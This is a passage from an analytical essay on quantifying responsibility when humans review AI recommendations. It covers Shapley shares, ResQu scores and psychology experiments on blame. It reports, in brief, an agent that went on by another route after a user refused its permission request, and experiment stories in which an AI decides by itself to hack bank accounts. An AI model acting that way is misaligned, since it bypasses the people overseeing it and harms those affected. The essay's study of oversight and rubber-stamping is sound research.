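Required sign-off and two independent routes give the same shares, although either party alone could have saved the patient in the first case and neither could alone in the second. This difference may not matter for dividing a bill, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next wrongful denial, because a more careful reviewer would help only in the first case.

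Sardianos and colleagues measure the difference with their synergy residual:

residual = [v(everyone) − Σ v(each party alone)]/v(everyone)

One proposal is to estimate v by replaying a recorded incident with some of the agents removed and counting how often the harm disappears. With our simple v, the residual is (1 − 2)/1 = −1 for required sign-off and (1 − 0)/1 = +1 for two independent routes. The residual cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. If three doctors must all sign off on the system's recommendation, it is (1 − 4)/1 = −3.

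The residual's designers meant it to expose "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. This pushes the residual towards +1. They acknowledge that innocent redundancy, such as a spare server that keeps a service running, has the same pattern.

The residual is one number for the whole group, so it doesn't divide responsibility into shares. Sardianos and colleagues call it "a comparison, not a decomposition" and warn against treating 1 minus the residual as the part of the harm that individuals caused. For required sign-off, that part would be 200% of the harm. They report the residual alongside Shapley shares. If we subtract what each party could have averted alone from its Shapley share, each party gets 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 under required sign-off and 1/2 − 0 = +1/2 with two independent routes. These differences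 add up to the residuals of −1 and +1.

Sardianos and colleagues say nobody has studied how the residual behaves when a structure is partly redundant and partly not. The reviewer with a colleague in reserve is a simple case. The system could have averted the denial by itself, but neither reviewer could, so the residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, the same as for a reviewer who copies the system. If we take the recommendation as given and include only the two reviewers, the residual is +1. Including the system hides the redundancy between the reviewers, so an investigator who suspects laundering among them should calculate their residual separately.

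### Blame and good oversight

If people know how blame will be divided, the rule also affects how they behave. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) tests this with two simulated agents who steer the same figure across a grid. The first agent chooses the moves and sometimes makes mistakes. The second can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so, much like a reviewer overseeing an automated system. The second agent follows the best policy given its beliefs about the first, and the researchers vary how accurate those beliefs are.

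To encourage good oversight, a rule should give the second agent the least blame when its beliefs are accurate, because it then intervenes as well as it can. The Shapley value did not do this, so an overseer could have reduced its share of the blame by misjudging the system.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also proved that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and what they call performance monotonicity all at once. Under performance monotonicity, a party's blame must not rise if it switches to conduct with an equally good or better result while everyone else's conduct stays the same. To see the conflict, suppose a developer can build a system that pays the claim, denies it outright, or denies it only if a reviewer approves the denial, and suppose the reviewer would approve. If the system requires approval, both parties could have averted the denial, so efficiency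 and symmetry require 1/2 each. If it denies the claim outright, the reviewer can't make a difference, so the developer must get 1. But the patient is denied in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires the developer's blame to be the same.

In this example, I would give up performance monotonicity, because a developer who lets the reviewer stop a denial acts better than one who does not. The result for the overseer on the grid is harder to defend.

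The researchers propose an alternative called average participation. For each possible group, this method divides what the group could have averted equally among the members who can ever make a difference, then averages the results over all the groups. Under required sign-off there are three groups (the system, the reviewer and both together), and each could have averted the denial. Each party therefore gets (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. With two independent routes, only the full group could have averted it, so each party gets (1/2)/3 = 1/6. The method distinguishes the two cases, but it leaves two thirds of the blame unassigned in the second. It also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

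| Arrangement | Shapley shares | Residual | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sign-off, or a veto window | System 1/2, reviewer 1/2 | −1 | System 1/2, reviewer 1/2 |
| Two independent routes | System 1/2, reviewer 1/2 | +1 | System 1/6, reviewer 1/6 |
| Reviewer copies the system | System 1, reviewer 0 | 0 | System 2/3, reviewer 0 |
| Second reviewer in reserve | System 2/3, reviewers 1/6 each | 0 | System 1/3, reviewers 4/21 each |

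### Larger shares for the more able

So far we have assumed that a party either could or could not have averted the harm. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley value to cases where an attempt to avert the harm might fail. They model the situation as a stochastic game, in which several agents act at the same time and chance partly determines what happens next. Here v(S) is the lowest probability of the harm that everyone else could achieve if the members of S act as they did. When chance plays no part, this gives the same shares as our simple v.

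In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance. They collide only if neither stops. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

- With both cars acting as they did, the probability of a crash is 1.
- If car 1 acts as it did and car 2 brakes, it is 0.6.
- If car 2 acts as it did and car 1 brakes, it is 0.2.
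- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Averaging over the two orders gives car 1 a share of ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. Car 2 gets ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked.

Car 1 gets the larger share because braking would have reduced the risk more. This is reasonable if both cars had the same duty to brake and nobody was to blame for the difference in how well they stopped, but less so if car 2 slides because its owner never replaced the tyres. The rule takes each party's abilities as given, so a party can reduce its share by becoming less able to prevent harm.

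For reviewers, ability depends largely on time. Suppose a system wrongly recommends a denial and a reviewer approves it unread. Further testing would have given the developer a 50% chance of removing the error. A reviewer with enough time has an 80% chance of catching it if she tries, but at the pace her employer sets she has only a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, Mu and Najib's rule gives the following shares:

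| Case | Reviewer | Developer | Employer | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 0.60 | 0.30 | not counted | 0.10 |
| Too little time | 0.15 | 0.45 | not counted | 0.40 |
| Too little time; she would have read the file if she had more | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Too little time; she would have approved it unread anyway | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If we don't count the employer as a party, the pace it sets shifts some of the reviewer's share to the developer and leaves the rest unassigned, as though the errors had become unavoidable. Counting the employer brings the unassigned part back down to 0.10. The employer's share then depends on what the reviewer would have done with more time, which we can't learn from a record of hurried approvals.

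*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes another way to handle leftover responsibility. Each party gets a weight based on its causal contribution and what it could foresee, and the remainder becomes an institutional share. This avoids Cooper's objection, because the individuals' weights no longer have to account for everything. But the total is always 1 only because the institutional share is defined as whatever remains. In the second row of the table, we would still have to decide whether the employer, the developer or a regulator is responsible for the missing 0.40.

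An agent's share can fall when we replace the outcome with a broader one that is still avoidable, although Mu and Najib also claim that it can't. Required sign-off is a counterexample to their claim. The outcome "the system recommended a denial and the reviewer approved it" implies the broader outcome "the system recommended a denial". The reviewer's share is 1/2 for the first outcome and 0 for the broader one, because she had no influence on the recommendation. An expert can therefore still remove the reviewer's share by choosing a broader outcome.

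### When a human would have made the same mistake

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that the Shapley value can blame those who contribute most to a task. They assign responsibility by category instead of by fraction. In the systems they consider, the AI decides a case alone if it is confident and otherwise flags it for a human. An error is "inevitable" if a human working without the AI would also have made it, and "avoidable" if not.

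| | A human alone would also have erred | A human alone would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the case | The human | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| The AI did not flag the case | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |

The test of the rule used 5,863 chest X-rays, some from patients with pneumonia. A simple neural network made the first diagnosis, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, which combines the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the proportion of pneumonia cases found, was 0.896 when ResNet-18 diagnosed every image and 0.831 when the simple network chose which images to flag for it. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable, and the simple network had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. The rule therefore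 assigns 2 errors to the human and 156 to the AI and the designer.

Because a neural network played the doctor, researchers could check what the "human" would have decided about every image. With a real doctor, we would usually have to guess. But people are often swayed by another system's suggestion and a network that classifies images is not, so we can learn little from the simulation about a doctor who would have been right alone but accepts a wrong recommendation.

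Qi and colleagues admit that their treatment of the 83 unflagged, inevitable errors may seem counterintuitive, because flagging those images would not have changed the result. They justify it with a standard for responsible AI, under which a system should always consider that asking a human might help. This claim about duty determines how they assign responsibility in more than half of the cases, but it is needed only to hold the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible. The AI's own diagnosis was a but-for cause of each of these errors, because a correct diagnosis would have been accepted without human review.

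For any one of the 83 patients, the failure to flag the image was causally redundant, and the designer could say so with as much justification as a reviewer whose colleague would have signed. We could still argue that the designer is responsible because a mechanism that fails to flag 156 errors across the whole set of images is clearly a bad one, but that is a judgement about the mechanism in general.

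The rule has a surprising effect in claims review, where a doctor must sign every denial and every case therefore counts as flagged. The doctor alone is responsible for a mistake she would have made without the system, but if she would have paid the claim and instead copies a wrong recommendation, the rule assigns the error only to the AI and the designer. Qi and colleagues seem not to have had such a doctor in mind, since they describe avoidable errors as ones that asking a human would have prevented.

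The result also depends on how much time we assume the doctor has when she works alone. With ten minutes per file she might catch the error, which would make the AI and the designer responsible, but with 1.2 seconds she would probably miss it and be responsible herself. Under this rule, an employer that sets a faster pace moves responsibility from the developer to the doctor. Under Mu and Najib's rule, the same change reduced the reviewer's share from 0.60 to 0.15.

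## Measuring a reviewer's contribution over many decisions

A degree of responsibility or a Shapley share concerns one harm. An insurer deciding whether its reviewers are worth employing needs to know how much difference they usually make over thousands of claims. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They set aside the formula 1/(k + 1) because it measures responsibility for a known set of actions after the event. A designer needs an average over future cases, in which both the human and the system will sometimes be wrong.

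### The share that the system leaves unexplained

The ResQu score relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a result is. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The score is

entropy(action, given the automation)/entropy(action)

The "action" is what finally happens, such as a payment or a denial. The numerator is how unpredictable the action remains, on average, once we know everything the automated part measured, inferred and recommended. If the system only gives a yes-or-no recommendation, we need to know only that recommendation.

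Suppose a reviewer decides 100 claims. The system recommends paying 50 and denying 50, and she overrides one recommendation of each kind. The insurer still pays 50 claims and denies 50, so the entropy of the action is 1 bit. If we know the recommendation, we can predict her decision correctly 98% of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.14 bits, so her score is 0.14.

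| Recommendations | What the reviewer does | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to pay, 50 to deny | Follows all of them | 0 |
| 50 to pay, 50 to deny | Overrides one of each kind | 0.14 |
| 50 to pay, 50 to deny | Overrides two denials | 0.12 |
| 50 to pay, 50 to deny | Tosses a coin for each claim | 1, on average over many claims |
| 50 to pay, 50 to deny | Reverses all of them | 0 |
| 100 to deny | Overrides two | 1 |
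| 100 to deny | Follows all of them | Undefined (0/0) |

A reviewer who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but still scores 0, because the recommendation predicts her decision perfectly. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. The score therefore measures how independent the decisions are of the system, and a high score is not evidence of good judgement.

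The last two rows matter for a process like Cigna's, where doctors saw claims that the program had already marked for denial. If the recommendation never varies, knowing it doesn't help us predict anything. To get a useful score, the insurer would have to include claims that the program recommended paying.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets and involves a human operator before it attacks. They assume the operator is rational and has some information of her own. If the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her score is below 20%, since she should usually defer to it. Time pressure aside, the score is the same whether the weapon needs her approval to attack or attacks unless she stops it. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because it doesn't ensure that the human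 has much influence.

### Ninety students inspect a factory's output

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model by asking students at Tel Aviv University to act as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but their lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

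The first experiment had 60 students. The researchers controlled how accurate the students could be by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. They measured accuracy by d′, the distance between the average good item and the average defective one in standard deviations. Half of the students had a d′ of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked with two systems, one with a d′ of 1, which classified 69% of items correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3, which classified 87% correctly. With each system, they judged 50 practice items and then 50 that counted.

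In the second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two systems with a d′ of 2.3. One system flagged 99.6% of defective items, but also 65% of good ones.

| Student | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
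| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | More accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | More accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.98, and the correlation between measured scores and felt contribution was 0.94. The scores therefore rose and fell together, but they were not necessarily equal. When less accurate students used the better system, they contributed more than three times as much as the model predicted. They overestimated their own ability, and their combined performance with the system had a d′ of only 2.0, which was worse than if they had accepted its classification every time.

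Students reported their felt contribution by answering three questions about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The measure is therefore closer to perceived influence than to guilt. Felt contribution depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas the doctors who denied van Terheyden's claim might have waited months to find out. Outside the laboratory, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to an operator's work, but only as a proof of concept.

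### Measures for a single decision

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that an average can't show who was responsible on a particular occasion. They return to this problem in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), starting from a scandal at the Swiss bank UBS. In 2011 the bank lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals after staff had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

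Their first retrospective measure is the ResQu score again, calculated from past decisions. The other two apply to a single event in which the human chose the action. One of these compares three estimates of the probabilities: one from the system's information alone, one from the human's own observations alone, and one that combines both. If D is the distance between two estimates, the human's share in forming the information is

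D(combined, system)/[D(combined, system) + D(combined, human)]

In one example, a system warns of a rare problem. The probability of the problem is 72% given the warning alone and 1% given the human's own observation alone. Given both, it is 8%, which is much closer to the human's figure, so the human's share is 79%.

The final measure asks how reasonable the action was:

e^U(action taken)/e^U(best action)

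U is the expected value of an action given everything the human knew. In the example, either correct decision is worth 10, a needless response to the warning costs 10, and missing a real problem costs 20. Dismissing the warning has an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6, and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. Dismissing it was the better choice, so its reasonableness is 1, even though the warning turned out to be correct.

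This is a useful protection against hindsight, but the number depends on the units used to value decisions. Suppose our reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommended denial is wrong and approves the denial anyway. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the expected value is −0.2 for approving the denial and 0.2 for rejecting it. The reasonableness of approving it is then e^(−0.4), or 0.67. Using values of 10 and −10 instead gives e^(−4), or 0.02, for the same choice.

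The result also depends on whose values we use, and Douer and Meyer use those the human attaches to each outcome. If refusing would cause the reviewer trouble worth 0.5 on the first scale, the expected value of refusing drops to −0.3, and approving becomes fully reasonable. An employer that punishes refusals could therefore make careless approvals look reasonable.

### How the same reviewer can score 0 and 1

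A reviewer who approves every recommendation under required sign-off has a ResQu score of 0 if the recommendations vary, but her degree of responsibility for each wrongful denial is 1. Both numbers can be right because the two measures treat her habit differently. ResQu takes the equation H = R as given, and under that equation her decisions add nothing to the system's. The counterfactual test replaces the equation with H ← 0, in which case the denial would not have gone out.

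An employer who wants to know whether the review process adds anything can look at the ResQu score. A program that approved everything would have produced the same company decisions as this reviewer. A patient who asks whether the doctor could have stopped a particular denial needs the counterfactual degree. Her score of 0 is not evidence that she didn't cause the denial, nor is her degree of 1 evidence that the company's review was meaningful.

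Because ResQu is based on the final action, it also detects some kinds of redundancy. Suppose a conscientious doctor refuses half of the recommended denials, but a colleague signs the rest. Every recommendation still takes effect, so the two reviewers together score 0. The first doctor's 50% approval rate would not reveal this.

### Does a low score reward inattention?

If we treated the ResQu score as a share of fault, a reviewer could reduce her share by doing her job worse, for example by no longer reading the files.

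Douer and Meyer write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving humans. Their score measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from "role" responsibility, meaning the duties a person must answer for. A reviewer who stops reading may have little causal responsibility and still fail in her duties. Their main concern is the opposite case, in which an operator is unfairly blamed for a system she could hardly influence. They also warn that people who notice how little they contribute may lose motivation or interfere more than they should.

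Their work suggests a better answer to the objection, which is to compare the measured score with the predicted one. The predicted score is what a rational person would get if she made full use of her own information. If it is 87% and a reviewer scores 5%, she is probably ignoring what she could see for herself. If it is 12%, a low score may be desirable, as the less accurate students showed by overriding a system that outperformed them.

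A low predicted score can itself result from bad design, though. The predicted score falls as the human's accuracy falls, and long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need, an effect Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to counteract this, for example by rotating reviewers and building pauses into the software. If a reviewer's low score matches the prediction, she may therefore not have been inattentive, but whoever designed her job may bear some responsibility.

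### Recent rates of approval and override

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands. Most of the commands are safe, so we would expect a high approval rate. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they don't simply accept everything.

To test how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and at one point replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and Anthropic published the results to support its move to automatic checks, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, approval was always the wrong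 answer in this experiment, so the results show how often people catch a bad request, which the 97% figure cannot.

The decline during a session is also a problem for ResQu, which assumes stable behaviour. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times. Permission requests pose a more basic problem. The agent always proposes to go ahead, so the score is 1 if the user ever refuses and undefined if she never does.

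Approval rates may also rise over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also commented on the code about a fifth less often in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

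A reviewer who is careful in one task may be less careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Medical studies can separate agreement from influence if they record what the doctor thought first. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Their first diagnosis already matched the system's in 801 cases. In the other 499, they switched to its answer 79.2% of the time. Final diagnoses alone would not show which group a case belonged to, although the recommendation probably made the difference only in the second group.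 After seeing the system's answers, clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the system had agreed with the correct diagnosis.

Reviewers can also be wrong to override a system. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, 15.95% of examiners' decisions went against correct advice from the system. Advice can have an effect even when agreement is high. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, physicians' choices matched the system's recommendation in 87.8% of cases, and treatment changed in 68.9%.

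These rates describe how people respond to recommendations and requests, but some users stop looking at requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had switched off the requests after facing hundreds in a session. These cases have no individual approvals to grade, so a causal model would need a variable for the earlier decision to allow everything.

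Approval rates also don't show what happens after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued by another route. If the other route would have led to the same harm, approving the first request was causally redundant, however rarely the user refuses.

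## How people judge reviewers and developers

The formal measures give different results for a reviewer whose refusal would have changed nothing, and her degree of responsibility can be anything from 0 to 1. One way to choose between the measures is to see which best matches people's judgments about such cases. Psychologists have made this comparison for several of them, first in cases involving groups of people and more recently in cases where a person and an AI system both contribute to the outcome.

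### Groups in which nobody was decisive

In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the Blame* (2010), participants played a game with three computer players in which everyone counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. The rule for combining the four answers into a group result varied between participants. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result. Their ratings depended on the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the but-for test did. People therefore seem to hold someone partly responsible for an outcome that others would have caused anyway.

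Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) built on this measure to model such overdetermined cases. They added "criticality", meaning how important a person's contribution seemed before anyone acted. Before a claim arrives, a doctor is critical if the insurer needs her signature in particular, but not if any of ten doctors can sign. The formula 1/(k + 1) leaves this out because k counts only the changes to what actually happened that would make the person's action decisive.

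Wu and Gerstenberg's *If Not Me, Then Who?* (2024) is closer to the case of the redundant reviewer. Its three experiments varied how many replacements a person had and how likely each was to be available. Participants held a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, so people partly accept the excuse that someone else would have done it.

Some of the formal measures share this pattern. As a colleague becomes more likely to sign in a reviewer's place, the reviewer's score falls sharply on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure and less sharply on the degree of blame with restricted contingencies. The unrestricted degree of blame and Braham and van Hees's verdict stay the same, so neither predicts what Wu and Gerstenberg found.

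Replaceability matters less directly when one person's choice affects another's. In three experiments in *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026), participants gave more responsibility to people who could influence others, especially if those people knew what effect they might have. This suggests that people would hold an employer or a developer more responsible for influencing a reviewer. People who had been open to influence got more responsibility than those who acted independently in some settings and less in others. The modified definition gives a degree of responsibility of 0 to a reviewer who copies the system and 1/2 to one who makes the same mistake independently, but these experiments don't show that people consistently draw that distinction.

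### A choice that made no difference

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, varied redundancy while keeping the actual events the same. Their 50 participants watched a car that had to cross a grid of streets and reach the driver's workplace before time ran out. The human driver had information about which roads were closed, and the AI driver had information about which were congested. At some point the AI asked the human whether to switch control, and whoever then had control drove the rest of the way. All 16 trips failed. After each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the human and the AI were.

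The trips came in eight pairs. Within a pair, the car took the same path and the human made the same decision about switching, but the traffic elsewhere on the grid differed. The car would have arrived at work on time in one trip if the human had made the opposite decision, while in the other it would have been late either way, so the human's decision was causally redundant.

Under the but-for test, the human's decision is a cause of the delay in the first trip but not in the second. Participants' ratings of the human differed by only 6.5 points out of 100 on average, and the 95% credible interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true difference could be zero. Many participants gave the human a higher rating when the decision mattered, but others gave the same rating or a slightly lower one. On average, participants also gave the human a higher rating when the decision was poor given what the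 human knew at the time.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then tried to predict the average ratings for each trip. For the human, their best model combined the chance that the other decision would have succeeded with how much one would have expected the human to make that decision. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the ratings, against 0.38 for a model that used only how long the human had driven. For the AI, the driving-time model did better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.64 for the counterfactual model. People may therefore consider what else could have been done when they judge a human, but judge an AI system by its actual behavior, although the AI's ratings varied little from trip to trip.

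The averages hide large differences between people. When the researchers compared six models of the human's responsibility separately for each participant, driving time alone was the best predictor for 21 of the 50. The combined model, which was best overall, was best for only three. With 16 ratings per person, these comparisons are noisy and tend to favour simple models. Even so, a formula that matched jurors' average view of a reviewer might match the views of few individual jurors.

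### The same act by a person or a machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five experiments in which a person's interaction with an AI system ends with the theft of millions of dollars from bank accounts. They recruited 50 people from Britain and the United States for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the others. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution, so we can compare their causal and counterfactual judgments.

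In the basic story, Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack the accounts. Other versions change who chooses the goal and the method, or swap the roles of Henry and the AI. The table gives the average ratings.

| Story | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Loss likely without Henry | Loss likely without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
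| Henry asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 | 29 | 31 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money, and he decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 23 | 46 |

When one party explicitly ordered the other to hack the bank, and the other did, participants thought that removing either party would have made the loss about equally unlikely. Required sign-off has the same structure, and both parties have degree 1. Yet participants rated Henry as the greater cause whether he gave the order or followed it. They also blamed him much more than the AI, at 87 to 47 when he gave the order and 87 to 57 when he followed it.

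In the other three stories, the party whose absence would have made the loss less likely also got the higher causal rating. But counterfactual ratings don't explain how causal ratings changed when Henry and the AI exchanged roles. In the role of asking for money without mentioning a crime, Henry got a causal rating of 51 and the AI got 27, although their counterfactual ratings, 41 and 46, did not differ significantly. Structural equations contain no information about whether a variable represents a person or a machine, so a measure based only on them has to treat the two stories alike.

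Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI system that follows orders has little autonomy, whereas a human can always refuse. That would also explain why Henry's rating stayed high when he obeyed the AI. A reviewer who approves an AI system's recommendation is in a similar position, since the system supplies the plan and she carries it out. However, Henry knew he was robbing a bank, while a doctor who signs a denial without reading it may believe it is correct, so we shouldn't expect people to judge her as harshly.

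Other experiments have found different patterns. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about the results of decisions shared by a human and an AI system. According to Carro and Lagnado, participants tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI. Carro and Lagnado also cite a study in which a robot got less blame than a human or a company for the same farming decision, and a health care study in which people judged humans and AI systems about equally. These experiments don't support a general rule that people blame either the human or the machine more.

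### When the developer enters the story

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added a developer to two of the stories. In one, Henry orders the AI to hack the bank. The developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Henry only asks the AI for money, then goes grocery shopping and leaves it unsupervised. The developer had not tested the AI properly, but expected users to supervise the AI continuously.

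| Story | Party | Cause | Blame | Could foresee it | Loss likely without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack; the developer ignored its own tests | Henry | 86 | 88 | 71 | 59 |
| | AI | 54 | 49 | 53 | 24 |
| | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 29 |
| Henry asks for money and leaves; the developer tested too little | Henry | 38 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| | AI | 73 | 68 | 61 | 19 |
| | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 | 28 |

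The story in which Henry leaves the AI alone is the closest to human oversight. His absence resembles a reviewer's inaction during a veto window, which has degree 1 if a veto would have worked. In the story, supervision only "might" have caught the hack in time, which may be one reason participants gave Henry a causal rating of 38. They gave the developer 82, which was more than twice Henry's rating but not significantly higher than the AI's.

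Participants' own counterfactual ratings explain little about how they judged Henry when he ordered the hack. They thought the loss would have been fairly likely without him, perhaps because another user could have made the same request, but they still blamed him most. If we treat the average ratings as probabilities, take the loss as certain given what everyone did, and ignore costs, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of how much an action raised the probability of the harm gives Henry 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, the developer 0.71 and the AI 0.76. Participants' blame ratings put the three parties in the opposite order.

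In the story where Henry leaves, the same calculation gives him 0.43, the developer 0.72 and the AI 0.81. Participants also blamed Henry least, but they blamed the developer more than the AI. The measure therefore matches participants' judgments least well when Henry meant to rob the bank. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately from blameworthiness, and participants may have combined the two in a single answer.

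Before the developer entered the story, participants rated the likelihood of the loss without the malicious Henry at 24. With the developer present, that rating rose to 59, but Henry's causal rating also went up, from 82 to 86. So participants did not excuse him when they learned that the harm was likely anyway. Someone who deliberately approves a harmful denial may likewise get no more sympathy because a colleague was willing to do the same, even if people accept replaceability as a partial excuse in more innocent cases.

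People blamed the developer about as much when it was ignorant because it had tested too little (82) as when it ignored its test results (78). But Henry's conduct also differed between the stories, so this is not a clean comparison of the two kinds of negligence.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the developer lowers people's ratings of the user and leaves those of the AI about the same. In the story where Henry asks only for money, his causal rating fell from 51 to 38. However, only the version without the developer said that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign. Their first experiment is a closer comparison because it mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, and Henry's rating there was 42. The drop from 42 to 38 is only four points, so the campaign may account for much of the apparent effect.

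Henry's causal rating dropped more when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, without mentioning a developer. His rating was then 25, well below both 51 and 42. When he explicitly ordered the hack, his rating stayed high, at 89. Carro and Lagnado compare the drop to overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes reduce each other's responsibility. But neither component could have robbed the bank without the other, so Chockler and Halpern's degree would be 1 for both, and Henry's would not change. An expert who describes a developer's software module by module might therefore make jurors think a reviewer contributed less, even when the reviewer's degree under the formula is the same.

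### Overseers with one action left

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and then rated their own responsibility, whereas participants in the earlier experiments judged other people. In each of ten flights, the drone ran into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group.

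Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to causing the crash and had known less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups, so the participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. This fits better with degrees of responsibility, which can fall for one person without rising for another, than with shares of a fixed total.

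On the last flight, every available action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Because the choice of action couldn't prevent the crash, it has degree 0 in every group if we model only this flight, just as a reviewer's choice does when she has no veto. A degree that is the same in every group can't explain why one group felt less responsible than the others.

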